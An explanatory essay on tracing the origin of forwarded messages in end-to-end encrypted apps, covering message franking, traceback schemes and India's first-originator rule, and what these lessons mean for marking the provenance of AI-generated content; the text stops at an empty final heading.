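# Tracing forwarded messages under encryption and tracing AI-generated content: what the first says about the second

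## What encrypted messaging promises and what tracing an origin means

In end-to-end encrypted messaging, only the sender and the intended recipients hold the keys, so the company carrying a message cannot read it. WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage all protect personal messages this way by default, and WhatsApp alone has about three billion users. Governments have asked such services to identify the account that first sent a forwarded message, usually because a false rumour or an illegal image has spread widely. India made this a legal requirement in 2021, and WhatsApp's challenge to it has been pending in the Delhi High Court since then, according to *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (Naregal, 2026). Cryptographers have designed ways to find the first sender while disclosing as little else as possible.

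AI has brought a second demand for tracing. AI companies and lawmakers want the text, images, audio and video that models produce to carry some sign of their origin, or provenance. In both fields, someone has a piece of content and wants to find its source. How far the lessons of tracing forwarded messages apply to AI-generated content depends on details, starting with what encryption promises.

### How end-to-end encryption works

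A message sent through a messaging app passes through the servers of the company that runs the service, the platform, on its way to the recipient. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes how encryption keeps the platform from reading it. Each user's device creates and stores a secret key that the platform never receives. The sender's device scrambles the readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable ciphertext. The platform delivers the ciphertext, and the recipient's device uses its secret key to turn it back into plaintext.

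Cryptographers call the resulting guarantee confidentiality. It means that the platform cannot learn anything about a message's content, not even its first letter or whether a given word occurs in it. The formal definition allows an eavesdropper to know the message's length, but requires that no feasible computation can guess any other fact about the text noticeably better than chance. *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023) is a survey of content moderation on encrypted services. Its definition of end-to-end encryption also requires that the recipient can tell if anyone altered the message on the way, and that the two ends can confirm each other's identities.

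Encryption does not stop a recipient from showing a message to somebody else. Users also have to trust the app, since it does the encrypting. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* promises that nobody outside a personal chat, "not even WhatsApp", can read it (some chats with businesses are exceptions), but the company does not publish the app's source code. Early in 2026, a group of users brought a class action alleging that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, can read their messages. Ars Technica's *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026) reported a similar suit in May. In *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*, the cryptographer Matthew Green found no solid evidence in the class-action complaint. He argued that a secret copy of everyone's messages would almost certainly show up in the app's code, which outside researchers have reverse-engineered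 several times. Trust in the app also matters for tracing, because tracing schemes change what the app sends along with each message.

### Content, metadata and "who sent what"

Encryption hides the content of messages but leaves the platform with much information about them, called metadata. In most widely used services, the platform knows the sender and recipient because it has to deliver the message, and it can observe the message's time and size. Researchers have built systems that hide one or both parties from the server, but Scheffler and Mayer treat these as the exception.

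Investigators use metadata. An FBI chart lists what the bureau could obtain from nine messaging apps as of November 2020. Given a search warrant, WhatsApp would disclose the contacts in a target's address book and the users who had the target in theirs, according to Just Security's *We Now Know What Information the FBI Can Obtain from Encrypted Messaging*. Under a pen register, a US order for collecting contact records as they arise, WhatsApp supplied the source and destination of each message every fifteen minutes, according to The Record's *FBI document shows what data can be obtained from encrypted messaging apps*. Just Security describes the metadata as key to the arrest and conviction of Natalie Edwards, a US Treasury official who leaked internal documents to a reporter with whom she exchanged hundreds of WhatsApp messages.

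Tracing concerns the link between a person and a particular piece of content, or "who sent what", which is distinct from both content and metadata. Once a message has gone viral, its content is no longer secret, but the fact that a given person sent it may be. For example, if copies of a leaflet calling for a strike are all over a factory, the employer gains little by reading it but would gain more from a list of the workers who forwarded it.

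Metadata is not enough to produce that list. The platform may know that one worker messaged forty colleagues on Tuesday, but not that any of those messages was the leaflet. Under the strict definition, confidentiality protects that information too, because whether a message is the leaflet is a fact about its plaintext. A platform that can establish this without help from either end has learned something encryption should hide, even though it could have read the leaflet on a noticeboard.

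### Asha, Bilal, Chitra and Dev

Suppose Asha writes a message warning that a local dairy sells contaminated milk. She sends it to Bilal, Bilal forwards it to Chitra, and Chitra forwards it to Dev. Dev thinks it is false and reports it to the platform. The originator is the account that first sent the message, in this case Asha's. The cryptography works the same way whether she is spreading a malicious rumour or works at the dairy and is telling the truth.

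| | Knows before the report | Learns from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | The text, and that she sent it to Bilal | Nothing, unless the platform takes action or notifies her |
| Bilal | The text, and that it came from Asha and went to Chitra | Nothing, with the same exception |
| Chitra | The text, and that it came from Bilal and went to Dev | Nothing, with the same exception |
| Dev | The text, and that it came from Chitra | Nothing, since the result of a trace goes to the platform |
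| Platform | That Asha messaged Bilal, Bilal messaged Chitra and Chitra messaged Dev, with times and sizes | The text, and as much of the chain as the scheme discloses |

Before the report, the platform has handled three deliveries but cannot reliably tell that they carried the same message. It might guess from matching sizes and times, but Bilal and Chitra send plenty of other messages, so it could be wrong. Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart (2019) introduced the tracing of reported messages in *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*. They wanted the platform to remain unable to link the deliveries reliably until somebody reports the message. They also wanted recipients to learn nothing of a message's history, so that Dev's copy gives no hint of Bilal or Asha.

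The design determines what the platform learns from a report. With message franking, a method that lets the platform check that a reported message is genuine, the platform learns the text and that Chitra sent it to Dev. Dev took part in that exchange and was free to disclose it. The traceback schemes of Tyagi and colleagues also trace the path back through Bilal to Asha, and one version identifies everyone who received the message by any route. Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh proposed source tracking as a more private alternative in *Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging*. It identifies Asha but not Bilal or Chitra.

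Both kinds of tracing give the platform information that Dev did not have. Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021), in *Outside Looking In*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, object to traceback for this reason. The platform would learn that Asha sent the message to Bilal, although neither of them had chosen to reveal it. They add that in a chain a thousand links long, one report would expose the 999 people who received the message earlier. Source tracking would not expose all these people, but it would still identify Asha without her consent.

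The originator isn't necessarily the author, either. Asha may have copied the warning from a website. The chain also breaks if someone passes the message on without using the app's forward button. Peale and colleagues acknowledge that a retyped message counts as a new one, so if Chitra had retyped the warning, a trace from Dev would have ended at her.

### Four properties of a tracing scheme

Cryptographers judge tracing schemes by four properties, and Peale and colleagues' definitions work for most of them. In a tracing scheme, confidentiality has to cover the forwarding history as well as the text. Until Dev reports the message, the platform cannot tell that the message Bilal sent to Chitra is the one Asha wrote. After he reports it, the platform learns only what the scheme allows.

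Accountability means that the platform can later trace any message the recipient's app accepts. Asha might install a modified app that leaves out the tracing data or replaces it with junk. If the scheme is accountable, her message fails a check and Bilal's app rejects it.

Unforgeability protects people against false accusation. Dev cannot invent a message and produce a valid report that names Asha as its source. Terms vary, and Tyagi and colleagues call this protection "trace accountability". Their scheme does let a dishonest user break the chain of forwards, but that user then appears to be the source. For example, if Chitra tampers with the data that links her copy to Bilal's, the trace stops at her.

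The fourth property, deniability, limits who can use a report. If Dev's report leaks to the dairy's lawyers, they cannot verify from it that Asha sent anything, because only the platform can check it. This is compatible with unforgeability, since only the platform needs to be able to rely on the report. This deniability is weaker than Signal's, under which, in Scheffler and Mayer's definition, no group of people, even one that includes the recipient, can prove that a sender sent a specific message. A tracing scheme has to give up some of that protection, and what remains depends on the platform's restraint. Peale and colleagues note that a platform could damage deniability by giving each message a unique number and publishing fingerprints of the genuine ones. Deniability also covers only cryptographic proof, so a court may still believe a screenshot or the platform's word.

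### Marks of origin on AI-generated content

Suppose Asha's message includes a picture of a filthy milking shed that she made with an online AI service. The picture has an origin earlier than her first message. Asha requested it through her account, and a model run by a company generated it. A provenance mark can identify the model, the company or the account, or the camera if the picture is an ordinary photograph.

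Marks also differ in where they are stored. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a signal in the content itself, usually one that people cannot perceive. It stays with the picture as it passes from Asha to Dev, provided the signal survives compression and editing. Content Credentials are a signed record attached to the file, which is lost if an app removes it. Alternatively, the picture can carry no mark, and the company can search its own records for a match. Forwarding the picture doesn't affect those records, but Dev has to ask the company to search them.

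The four properties apply here too, with some adjustment. Confidentiality now depends on whether Dev, by examining the picture, learns something about Asha or only that a machine made it. Accountability fails if Asha can remove the mark or use a model that never applied one. Unforgeability matters because, if the shed is real and the photograph genuine, the dairy would benefit from adding an AI company's mark to make the photograph look AI-generated. Deniability is often no longer a goal, since a signed record is meant for anyone to verify.

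The first large difference from messaging is that a company hosting an AI service normally sees the output the service produces. Big models need more computing power than a phone or laptop has, so the company's servers usually receive the user's request and generate the response. Knodel and colleagues report that companies commonly collect user data by default, and that the logs may include requests and responses. The image company may therefore have a record tying Asha's account to the picture, even if it has not marked the picture. A messaging platform has no such record because encryption hides the content from it, but the image company does not see Asha send the picture to Bilal.

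Exceptions include smaller models, which can run on Asha's own device without any company seeing the result, and services that process requests inside trusted hardware. This is a sealed part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's owner from seeing the data, and WhatsApp uses it for some of its optional AI features. With an ordinary hosted service, though, tracing uses information the company already has, so the privacy questions are how long the company keeps the records and who may search them.

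### Five questions for every case

In *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compare messaging schemes by the rule that permits a trace and by whom users must trust. A comparison that also includes AI marks involves five questions.

1. What does the trace or mark name? It may be a model, a company, a device or an account, and an account is still not quite a person.
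2. Who can trace? In some designs the platform can do it alone, in others several organisations have to agree, and with a public detector anyone can.
3. What triggers a trace? Dev's single report is enough in the earliest schemes. Later ones wait for several reports or for a match with a list of banned content. Branco, Green and colleagues (2025), in *How to Trace Viral Content in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*, require that the message has travelled a long forwarding path. A detector for a watermark may need no trigger beyond somebody's curiosity.
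4. What does it expose about everyone else? This covers Bilal and Chitra, who only forwarded the message, as well as all the users whose apps attach tracing data to messages that nobody ever reports.
5. What happens when a participant cheats? Asha may alter her app and Dev may lie, but the platform is a participant too. Wang and colleagues warn that a malicious one could use its tracing power to monitor innocent messages on politically sensitive subjects.

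## Message franking at Facebook and what a report proves

When Dev reports the dairy warning, the platform has no readable copy to compare with his, and he could have typed the text himself. Facebook faced this problem in 2016, when it added an optional encrypted mode called Secret Conversations to Messenger. According to the abstract of a Facebook talk in the University of Oxford's *Seminar series*, the company wanted about as much confidence in reports of encrypted messages as in reports of ordinary ones, which it could look up on its own servers. Its solution was message franking, named after the marks that post offices stamp on letters.

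Franking is the only method of its kind that a company has deployed at scale. Messenger began encrypting personal one-to-one chats by default in December 2023, and Meta's *Building end to end security for Messenger* (2023) describes the new system as building on WhatsApp and Secret Conversations. Users can still report messages, and Meta's *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023) says nobody at the company can see a message "unless you choose to report a message to us". Kamara and colleagues point out that not every encrypted service has franking.

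### One message from Chitra to Dev

Franking relies on HMAC, a standard function that computes a short code, called a tag, from a secret key and a text. Changing the key or a single letter of the text gives a completely different tag. Without the key, nobody can work out the right tag for a text or learn anything about the text from its tag.

Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016) sets out the protocol. Applied to the warning that Chitra forwards to Dev, it works like this:

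1. Chitra's phone picks a random 256-bit number, NF, and packs it together with the message into a string, M. It computes a franking tag, TF = HMAC(NF, M).
2. The phone encrypts M, which has NF inside it, and sends the ciphertext and TF to the platform. It then destroys any other copies of NF.
3. The platform cannot read M, but it knows the sender, the recipient and the time, which together make up the context. It joins the context to TF and uses its own secret key, KF, to compute a reporting tag, RF = HMAC(KF, TF || context).
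4. Dev's phone receives the ciphertext and both tags. It decrypts M, finds NF and checks that TF is correct. If so, it displays the message and stores M, NF, TF, RF and the context. Otherwise it discards the message without showing it.
5. If Dev reports the message, his phone sends M, NF, RF and the context to the platform. The platform recomputes TF from M and NF, and then uses KF to check RF.

If Dev changed the text before reporting it, the platform would compute a different TF, and RF would no longer match. To pass the check, he would have to forge a tag without knowing KF or find a different message that produced the same TF. Both are infeasible under standard assumptions about HMAC and the hash function it uses. This property is unforgeability, which Scheffler and Mayer call receiver binding because it ties the recipient to the message that arrived.

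Chitra might instead cheat by sending a junk tag, so that no report of her message could succeed. The check on Dev's phone prevents this by ensuring that he never sees a message he couldn't report. This property is called accountability, or sender binding.

A valid report therefore proves to the platform that Chitra's account sent Dev this exact text at the recorded time. It does not prove that she wrote the text or show where she got it. When she forwarded Bilal's message, her phone picked a new NF and computed a new tag, neither of which refers to Bilal. Facebook assumes that phones work as designed, so the report would still name Chitra if malware on her phone had sent the message.

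Even this limited proof can protect the person reporting. In an example from Kamara and colleagues, someone who receives an image of child sexual abuse can use franking to show that they were its recipient and not its source. Chitra could defend herself in the same way, but only by reporting the copy she received from Bilal.

### Why unreported messages stay private

Unreported messages stay private mainly because of the random number NF. If TF were a simple fingerprint of the text, the platform could find out who has been sending the dairy warning by computing the fingerprint and searching for matches. But every message has its own NF, so the tags on Bilal's copy and Chitra's copy look unrelated, and the platform can't recompute either. When Dev reports Chitra's message, he discloses only that message's NF, which doesn't help the platform check anyone else's.

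If Dev's report leaks to the dairy's lawyers, they can check that TF matches the text and NF, but Dev could have made up all three. Only RF ties them to Chitra, and the lawyers can't check RF without KF, so Chitra can deny having sent the message. Facebook promises this deniability on the condition that KF never becomes public, and it replaces the key periodically.

Chitra has no such deniability towards the platform, which Scheffler and Mayer describe as a subtle drawback of franking. The platform could also frame her by computing a valid RF for a message she never sent, because HMAC uses the same key to make a tag and to check it.

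### The image that could not be reported

Facebook's franking scheme processes each message three times, which is slow for large files. Messenger therefore encrypted images and videos separately with AES-GCM, a fast standard method. It then franked a short message containing the file's key, its identifier on the server and a fingerprint of the encrypted file.

*Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2018) showed that a malicious sender could exploit this arrangement so that the recipient would see an abusive image, but a report of it would give Facebook's moderators a harmless one. The demonstration used a picture of a salamander as the "abusive" image and a picture of a kitten as the harmless one. Both displayed correctly in Messenger, but the moderators would have received only the kitten.

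The flaw arose because AES-GCM does not commit to one plaintext. It keeps a file secret from anyone without the key, but a sender who controls the keys can make one encrypted file that opens as different pictures under two keys. Facebook's reporting software treated each encrypted file as one picture, so it discarded the second picture as a duplicate. This broke accountability, because a sender could keep the second picture out of a report. Unforgeability still held, because the flaw did not help recipients frame anyone.

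Facebook paid the researchers a bug bounty and changed its server software to handle duplicates more carefully. It didn't change the encryption, because that would have meant updating everyone's app and staying compatible with older versions. Dodis and colleagues considered this fix fragile, because a later change to the app or the server could expose the flaw again. They recommended encryption that commits to its plaintext, and designed a version that needs only one pass over the file with a standard hash function. They also showed that no design that uses as little computation as AES-GCM could commit to its plaintext.

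Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart had earlier proved that Facebook's scheme for text messages was secure. The attack did not contradict their proof, which didn't cover the way Messenger combined that scheme with a second kind of encryption for attachments, or the server code that put reports together. Accountability requires a moderator to see the same picture that appeared on Dev's screen, and any piece of software between the two can make the pictures differ. Much of that software was closed source, and Dodis and colleagues needed Facebook's help to understand how their attack worked against it.

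### Kobeissi's case that franking is already traceability

In 2021 WhatsApp, which was suing the Indian government over its traceability rule, published an article saying that experts agreed traceability breaks end-to-end encryption. The applied cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi replied in *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2021) that no such technical consensus existed. The sources WhatsApp quoted were legal and social non-profits, and its parent company, Facebook, already ran a system in Messenger that Kobeissi described as "secure traceability cloaked in the veneer of abuse reporting". Reporting is voluntary, but Messenger computes the tags for every message.

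Kobeissi proposed turning the report into a tracing request. The government would submit the text it wants to trace, along with NF, RF and the context, and Facebook would check them exactly as it checks a report. The context includes a timestamp, so sorting the tags by date would reveal the originator. Kobeissi thought this would require only "minor changes" to the app and sharing KF with the government. Because the government would already have the text, it would not be reading private messages as it would with a wiretap.

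Recomputing a tag requires NF as well as the text, and after delivery the only copy of NF is on the recipient's phone. Suppose Asha sent a message to Bilal at 9:00, Bilal forwarded it to Chitra at 11:00, and Chitra forwarded it to Dev at 15:00. Dev can supply the NF for the 15:00 message, which identifies Chitra as its sender. If Chitra also cooperates, the earliest tag identifies Bilal. Asha is identified only if Bilal hands over the message he received at 9:00. Sorting by date therefore finds the earliest sender among the reported messages, who may not be the originator.

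Sharing KF would not close this gap, because KF plays no part in computing TF. It would let the government check leaked reports, which would end the deniability that Facebook promises, and forge new ones. The "minor changes" to the app would have to close the gap. For instance, every phone could send NF to the platform, or the app could replace TF with a tag that anyone who knows the text can compute. The platform could then test all its users' messages against any text, such as the strike leaflet, and list everyone who had sent it.

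In *Thinking about traceability* (2021), Matthew Green shared some of Kobeissi's dissatisfaction with WhatsApp's claim and called "impossible" a strong word that depends on one's assumptions. He distinguished forced tracing from cooperative tracing, in which the police ask Dev, then Chitra, then Bilal where the message came from. This does not break encryption, because they are sharing information they already have. Franking would strengthen cooperative tracing, because the platform could confirm each step. But tracing stops as soon as someone refuses or no longer has the message. Disappearing messages make this more likely. In Secret Conversations, the phone deletes them soon after they expire, leaving just enough time to report them.

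Kobeissi was right that franking supplies part of what a tracing system needs. Every message carries a tag, and phones reject messages with wrong tags. Franking does not link one copy of a message to the next. The traceback and source-tracking schemes add that link.

### Reporting a conversation instead of a message

Even between two people, a genuine message can give a false impression. Suppose Dev sends Chitra a joke and then tells her that his uncle has died. Chitra replies "Ha, brilliant" to the joke, but her reply reaches the platform two seconds after the news. If Dev reports only the news and the reply, Chitra seems to be laughing at a death. Franking would confirm that both messages were genuine, and the timestamps would strengthen the false impression.

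Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, designed a protocol for such cases. They point out that moderators usually need to see more than one message, and existing reporting systems already send them some of the surrounding conversation. Ordinary franking verifies those messages one at a time, so a dishonest user can leave some out without anyone noticing. It also covers only the messages a person received, so Chitra has no verified way to include her own side of the conversation. The platform has no way to check whether the message she says she sent was one that Dev's phone accepted.

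An earlier proposal by Chen and Fischlin had the users' apps record the order of messages. Namavari and Ristenpart found that a tampered app could record a false order, so that the victim saw an upsetting sequence but could report only a more innocent one. In their own design, the platform keeps the record. It uses four counters for each two-person conversation to track how many messages each person has sent and received. Whenever someone sends a message or their phone confirms receiving a valid one, the platform issues a tagged receipt with that person's current counts.

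| Event | Counts on the receipt |
|---|---|
| Dev sends the joke | Dev: 1 sent, 0 received |
| Chitra's phone receives the joke | Chitra: 0 sent, 1 received |
| Dev sends the news about his uncle | Dev: 2 sent, 0 received |
| Chitra sends "Ha, brilliant" | Chitra: 1 sent, 1 received |
| Chitra's phone receives the news | Chitra: 1 sent, 2 received |

The receipt for Chitra's reply shows that her phone had received only one message when she sent it. If Dev leaves out the joke, the news still carries the count "2 sent", so a moderator can see that an earlier message is missing and ask for it. Either of them can also redact a message, hiding its text but leaving its place in the sequence visible.

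The protocol has two main guarantees. Transcript reportability extends accountability to whole conversations, so a dishonest user cannot stop an honest one from reporting any selection of the messages that both phones have accepted, including the honest user's own. Transcript integrity extends unforgeability, so even if both users cheat, they cannot get a report accepted if it contradicts the order in which the platform handled the messages, or get two reports accepted if they contradict each other. Namavari and Ristenpart prove that anyone who could do so could also forge the platform's tags or find two messages that fit the same commitment. Users have to trust the platform about the order of messages, but it can't read unreported messages.

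Dev's phone could still refuse to confirm a message from Chitra, which would stop her from reporting it. Her app could notice and end the conversation, but she couldn't prove to a moderator what his phone had done. The counters are also a burden for a service with billions of users, though a variant stores them on the phones and relies on honest users to report anyone who reuses an old count. The protocol extends to group chats, with two counters for each member. In every version, the record covers a single conversation, so Dev could report everything he and Chitra ever wrote to each other without giving the platform any verified link to Bilal or Asha.

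## India's rule on the first originator of a message

Franking can confirm that Chitra sent Dev the dairy warning, but it cannot trace the warning back to Asha. The Indian government began asking for a way to do that after a series of killings. In 2018, rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp, and crowds in several states attacked strangers they took for the kidnappers. On 1 July, a crowd in Rainpada, a village in Maharashtra, beat five men to death. False forwarded messages led to more than thirty lynchings that year, according to The Next Web's *India's new idea for tracing WhatsApp messages is deeply flawed*.

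WhatsApp began labelling forwarded messages, ran a publicity campaign against fake news and cut the number of groups a user could forward a message to at once from 250 to five. The government thought these measures might not be enough. An official quoted in the Centre for Internet and Society's *Find ways to trace origin of messages* called tracing "very much doable" and said the government was not asking WhatsApp to look into the contents of messages.

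In December 2018 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published draft rules with a tracing requirement. It received 171 comments, according to the press release *Government notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules* (Embassy of India, Cairo). The purpose had widened by the time the ministry issued the final rules in February 2021. In 2020 a parliamentary committee on pornography had recommended that platforms be able to identify the first originator of such material. MeitY's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021) gives riots, mob lynching and the sexual abuse of children as reasons for the rules.

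### What Rule 4(2) requires

The tracing requirement is Rule 4(2) of the IT Rules 2021, which the ministry made under the Information Technology Act of 2000. It applies to services "primarily in the nature of messaging" that have at least five million registered users in India. When such a service receives a valid order, it must "enable the identification of the first originator" of a message.

The order can come from a court or from a government official acting under Section 69 of the Information Technology Act, which covers interception and decryption. A trace therefore does not always need a judge's approval. The order must include an electronic copy of the message, so the police, like Dev, start with the text.

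An order must serve to prevent, investigate or punish certain offences. These are offences related to India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states or public order, incitement to any of these, and offences involving rape, sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material. The rule also sets a threshold of five years' imprisonment. If Asha's warning about the dairy were only defamatory, it would probably not qualify, because defamation carries at most two years in prison in India. But if a crowd burned the dairy down, the police could treat the message as a matter of public order.

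The rule forbids an order where "other less intrusive means are effective" in identifying the originator. The service does not have to disclose the contents of any message, any other information about the originator, or anything about its other users. In practice, MeitY wants the originator's registration details. These protections limit what the service hands over in response to an order, but not what it has to record beforehand to be able to respond. Most of the dispute is about this recording.

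If the originator is outside India, the rule treats the first person to send the message within India as the first originator. If Asha wrote her warning in Dubai and Bilal received it in Chennai and was the first to forward it within India, Bilal would count as the first originator. *Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Environments* (2024), from the non-profit Internet Society, points out that a service could be sure who was in India only by tracking its users' locations. Even then, a user could disguise their location with a VPN. The service would also have to trace messages sent by people outside India.

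A service that does not comply loses its immunity under Section 79 of the Act, which normally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

### Kamakoti's originator tag

The rule leaves the method of tracing to the services. The best-known proposal came from a Madras High Court case that began in 2018 with petitions to link social media accounts to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. According to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Why the Madras HC case on WhatsApp traceability could have wider ramifications*, the court asked V. Kamakoti, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and a member of the government's National Security Advisory Board, whether tracing was feasible. In a lecture reported in Gulf Today's *WhatsApp messages can be traced without diluting end to end encryption* (2019), Kamakoti said, "I can show that it is possible."

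In his July 2019 submission, Kamakoti proposed attaching the originator's identity to each new message. When Asha writes her warning, her app adds a tag with her phone number. When Bilal and Chitra forward it, their apps keep Asha's tag, so Dev's copy includes it too. Inc42's *Madras High Court Reviews Suggestions For Tracing WhatsApp Messages* describes an open version, in which every recipient can see who the originator is.

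The open version would identify Asha to everyone her message reaches. If she works at the dairy, her manager could find out from a forwarded copy that she wrote it. The alternative is to encrypt the tag. The Internet Society's *Traceability and Cybersecurity* (2020) explains that the app would do this with a public key supplied by WhatsApp. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only WhatsApp would have the private key needed to decrypt the tag. It would do so in response to a court order.

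Kamakoti also wanted senders to mark each message as forwardable or not. If Asha marks her message as not forwardable and Bilal forwards it anyway, Bilal becomes the originator. The same happens to anyone who alters a message or copies and pastes it, according to Communications Today. This scheme assigns responsibility more than it finds a source. Asha could send a rumour to a large group and mark it as not forwardable, and the first person to forward it would be held responsible for its spread.

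How much the encrypted tag reveals depends on whether WhatsApp's servers can see it. If they can, the Internet Society warns, someone who compromised the company holding the private key could receive and decrypt the tags, and so see when a particular user was sending a message. If each tag instead travelled inside the end-to-end encrypted message, WhatsApp could use its key to read the tag only after somebody supplied a recipient's copy.

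### The assumption of an honest app

A more basic problem is that the tag comes from the sender's own app. In its response to Kamakoti, quoted by the Internet Society, WhatsApp said that people could use modified versions of the app to attribute a message to a different phone number. Because anyone can use the public key, Asha's altered app could encrypt her neighbour's number in place of her own. WhatsApp could see that the message came from Asha's account, but because the message is encrypted, it couldn't tell whether she wrote it or was forwarding something her neighbour wrote.

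Manoj Prabhakaran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, made a similar objection in an expert submission that the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, filed with the court. According to the summary in *IFF Files IIT-Bombay Professor's Submission In Madras HC* (Anthony, 2019), he argued that Kamakoti's method was open to falsification and would be ineffective in the long term, and that adding a backdoor, a deliberate way around the encryption, would harm users' privacy and security. The foundation urged the court to leave decisions about how to design an encrypted service to a policy process involving experts.

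Matthew Green pointed out how much depends on assuming that everyone runs the official app. If everyone does, Kamakoti's simple tag is enough to identify the originator, and there is little reason to build anything more elaborate. But a criminal using a different app can avoid or falsify the tag. The cryptographic schemes for tracing forwarded messages try to do without this assumption by having the recipient's phone check the tracing data, much as it checks a franking tag.

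Most people who start a rumour probably use the app they downloaded from an app store, so a tag would identify them. But tags would work worst against organised campaigns, and a false tag could lead the police to an innocent person.

A digital signature would reduce the risk of framing. Asha's phone would sign the text with a secret key, so nobody without the key could attach her name to words she had not sent. She could still avoid being traced by sending the message from another account. The signature would also weaken deniability, because anyone who obtained it in readable form could prove to others that her phone had signed the text. Even a genuine signature identifies only a device or an account. The Internet Society notes that somebody else may have been using the phone, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

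### A database of message hashes

MeitY describes the second method in its answers to questions about the rules. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a message. Identical messages have the same hash, but even a slight change produces a different one. The police would supply a copy of the message, and the service would compute the copy's hash and look for the earliest match in its records.

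WhatsApp cannot compute these hashes on its servers, which receive only ciphertext. As Anand Venkatanarayanan explained to MediaNama (2021), the hash of an encrypted message does not match the hash of its plaintext, and the encryption keys change with every message. Even if WhatsApp had stored every encrypted message, it could not match any of them to the police's copy. The app would therefore have to hash each message before encrypting it and send the hash to the company, which would store it with the sender's account and the time.

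Twenty organisations and individuals objected to both methods in a joint letter to the ministry, ARTICLE 19's *International group of organizations and individuals call on MeitY* (2022). They argued that hashes on WhatsApp and Signal also depend on the identities of the sender and recipient. A search for the message Chitra sent to Dev would then find her copy but not the one Asha sent to Bilal.

This is a good objection to searching for data that the apps already produce, but it does not rule out the ministry's proposal, because a redesigned app could hash the text alone. The Internet Society, which raises the same objection, explains that anybody with access to the database could then compute the hash of a common phrase and find everyone who had sent it.

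Small changes to a message defeat the search because they change its hash. ARTICLE 19 and the other signatories give the example of "hey there!" and "Hey There!!", which have different hashes. Converting a picture to another file format also changes its hash, as the Indian legal group SFLC.in (2020) notes. Some fingerprinting techniques tolerate such changes by comparing features of the picture or sound, but they can miss copies and produce false matches. In a tracing system, a false match could identify somebody who never sent the content.

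The signatories' other example shows that "first originator" is ambiguous. User A sends an image to user B, and it goes no further. A few days later, user C finds the same image on social media and sends it to three people, and it goes viral. A hash database would identify A, who sent the image first, while Kamakoti's tag would identify C, who started the chain that reached the police. The rule does not make clear which of them is the first originator.

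The same difference appears when the police trace the dairy warning from Dev's copy:

| What happened | Originator tag names | Hash database names |
|---|---|---|
| Bilal and Chitra used the forward button | Asha | Asha |
| Chitra copied the text into a new message | Chitra | Asha |
| Chitra changed one word | Chitra | Chitra |
| Asha was abroad and Bilal was in India | Asha, with no record of Bilal | Bilal, if the service knows where each sender was |
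| Asha's altered app sent false tracing data | Whomever she chose | Bilal |

In the last case, Asha's phone sent a false hash and Bilal's app sent the correct one, so the earliest matching record is Bilal's and he appears to be the originator.

### WhatsApp's case and the ministry's reply

WhatsApp petitioned the Delhi High Court on 25 May 2021, the day before the requirement took effect. Its central argument applies to either method. Nobody can predict which message an order will cover, so WhatsApp (2021) said it would have to make every message sent in India traceable, with no end date. In its view, this "breaks end-to-end encryption" and infringes the privacy of more than 400 million Indian users, nearly all of whom will never interest the police.

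WhatsApp's legal case relies on *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. Under that judgment, an intrusion on privacy must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. WhatsApp argued that no Act of Parliament requires tracing, that the rule allows orders without prior review by a judge, and that recording the origin of everyone's messages is not the least restrictive way to catch a few offenders. It also said that journalists and activists would speak less freely for fear of retaliation.

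MeitY said in its published answers that it did not intend "to break or weaken the encryption in any way". It said the police would already have the message and would ask only for the sender's registration details. The ministry emphasised that a service could not trace anyone on its own initiative, and that tracing orders could be issued only for listed offences and when no alternative would work. It also argued that a company cannot enforce terms that forbid certain content unless it can find out who shares that content.

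That last argument is not enough to support the ministry's case, because Messenger enforces its terms on encrypted messages through franking and users' reports, without identifying anyone beyond the account that sent the reported message. The ministry's claim that a trace need not reveal the text of any message is stronger. But encryption also hides whether a particular person sent a particular text, and a database of plain hashes would let the company discover that at any time, so WhatsApp's claim is correct for this method.

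The claim is weaker against an encrypted tag that travels inside the message, because the company would learn nothing from the tag until a recipient handed over a copy of the message. But Asha would no longer decide whether to identify herself to people beyond Bilal, because her app would attach identifying information to everything she writes.

Green distinguishes between cooperative and enforced tracing, and notes that the police would not need a new law if Dev, Chitra and Bilal always cooperated. Enforced tracing has to work even when people refuse, lose their phones or delete their messages, so the app must store or attach the tracing information in advance, whether or not the user wants it to.

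Under the rule's "less intrusive means" condition, the police may not obtain an order if less intrusive means, such as asking Chitra and Bilal, succeed. But WhatsApp has to prepare for an order before it knows whether they will succeed, so the condition can reduce the number of traces without reducing the number of messages that the service must make traceable. Kapil Sibal, a lawyer for WhatsApp, had already told the Madras High Court that the company would have to record "each and every" message, according to Bar and Bench.

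WhatsApp's position was less clear-cut than its petition suggests. According to the experts whom the Internet Society convened in 2020, WhatsApp's servers could not see the contents of pictures and videos, but they could estimate how often users had forwarded the same encrypted file, which WhatsApp used to fight spam. Someone with an unencrypted copy might be able to infer the file's history. Green regarded such shortcuts, which save a server from storing the same file many times, as a privacy weakness that designers should avoid.

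### The rule in court

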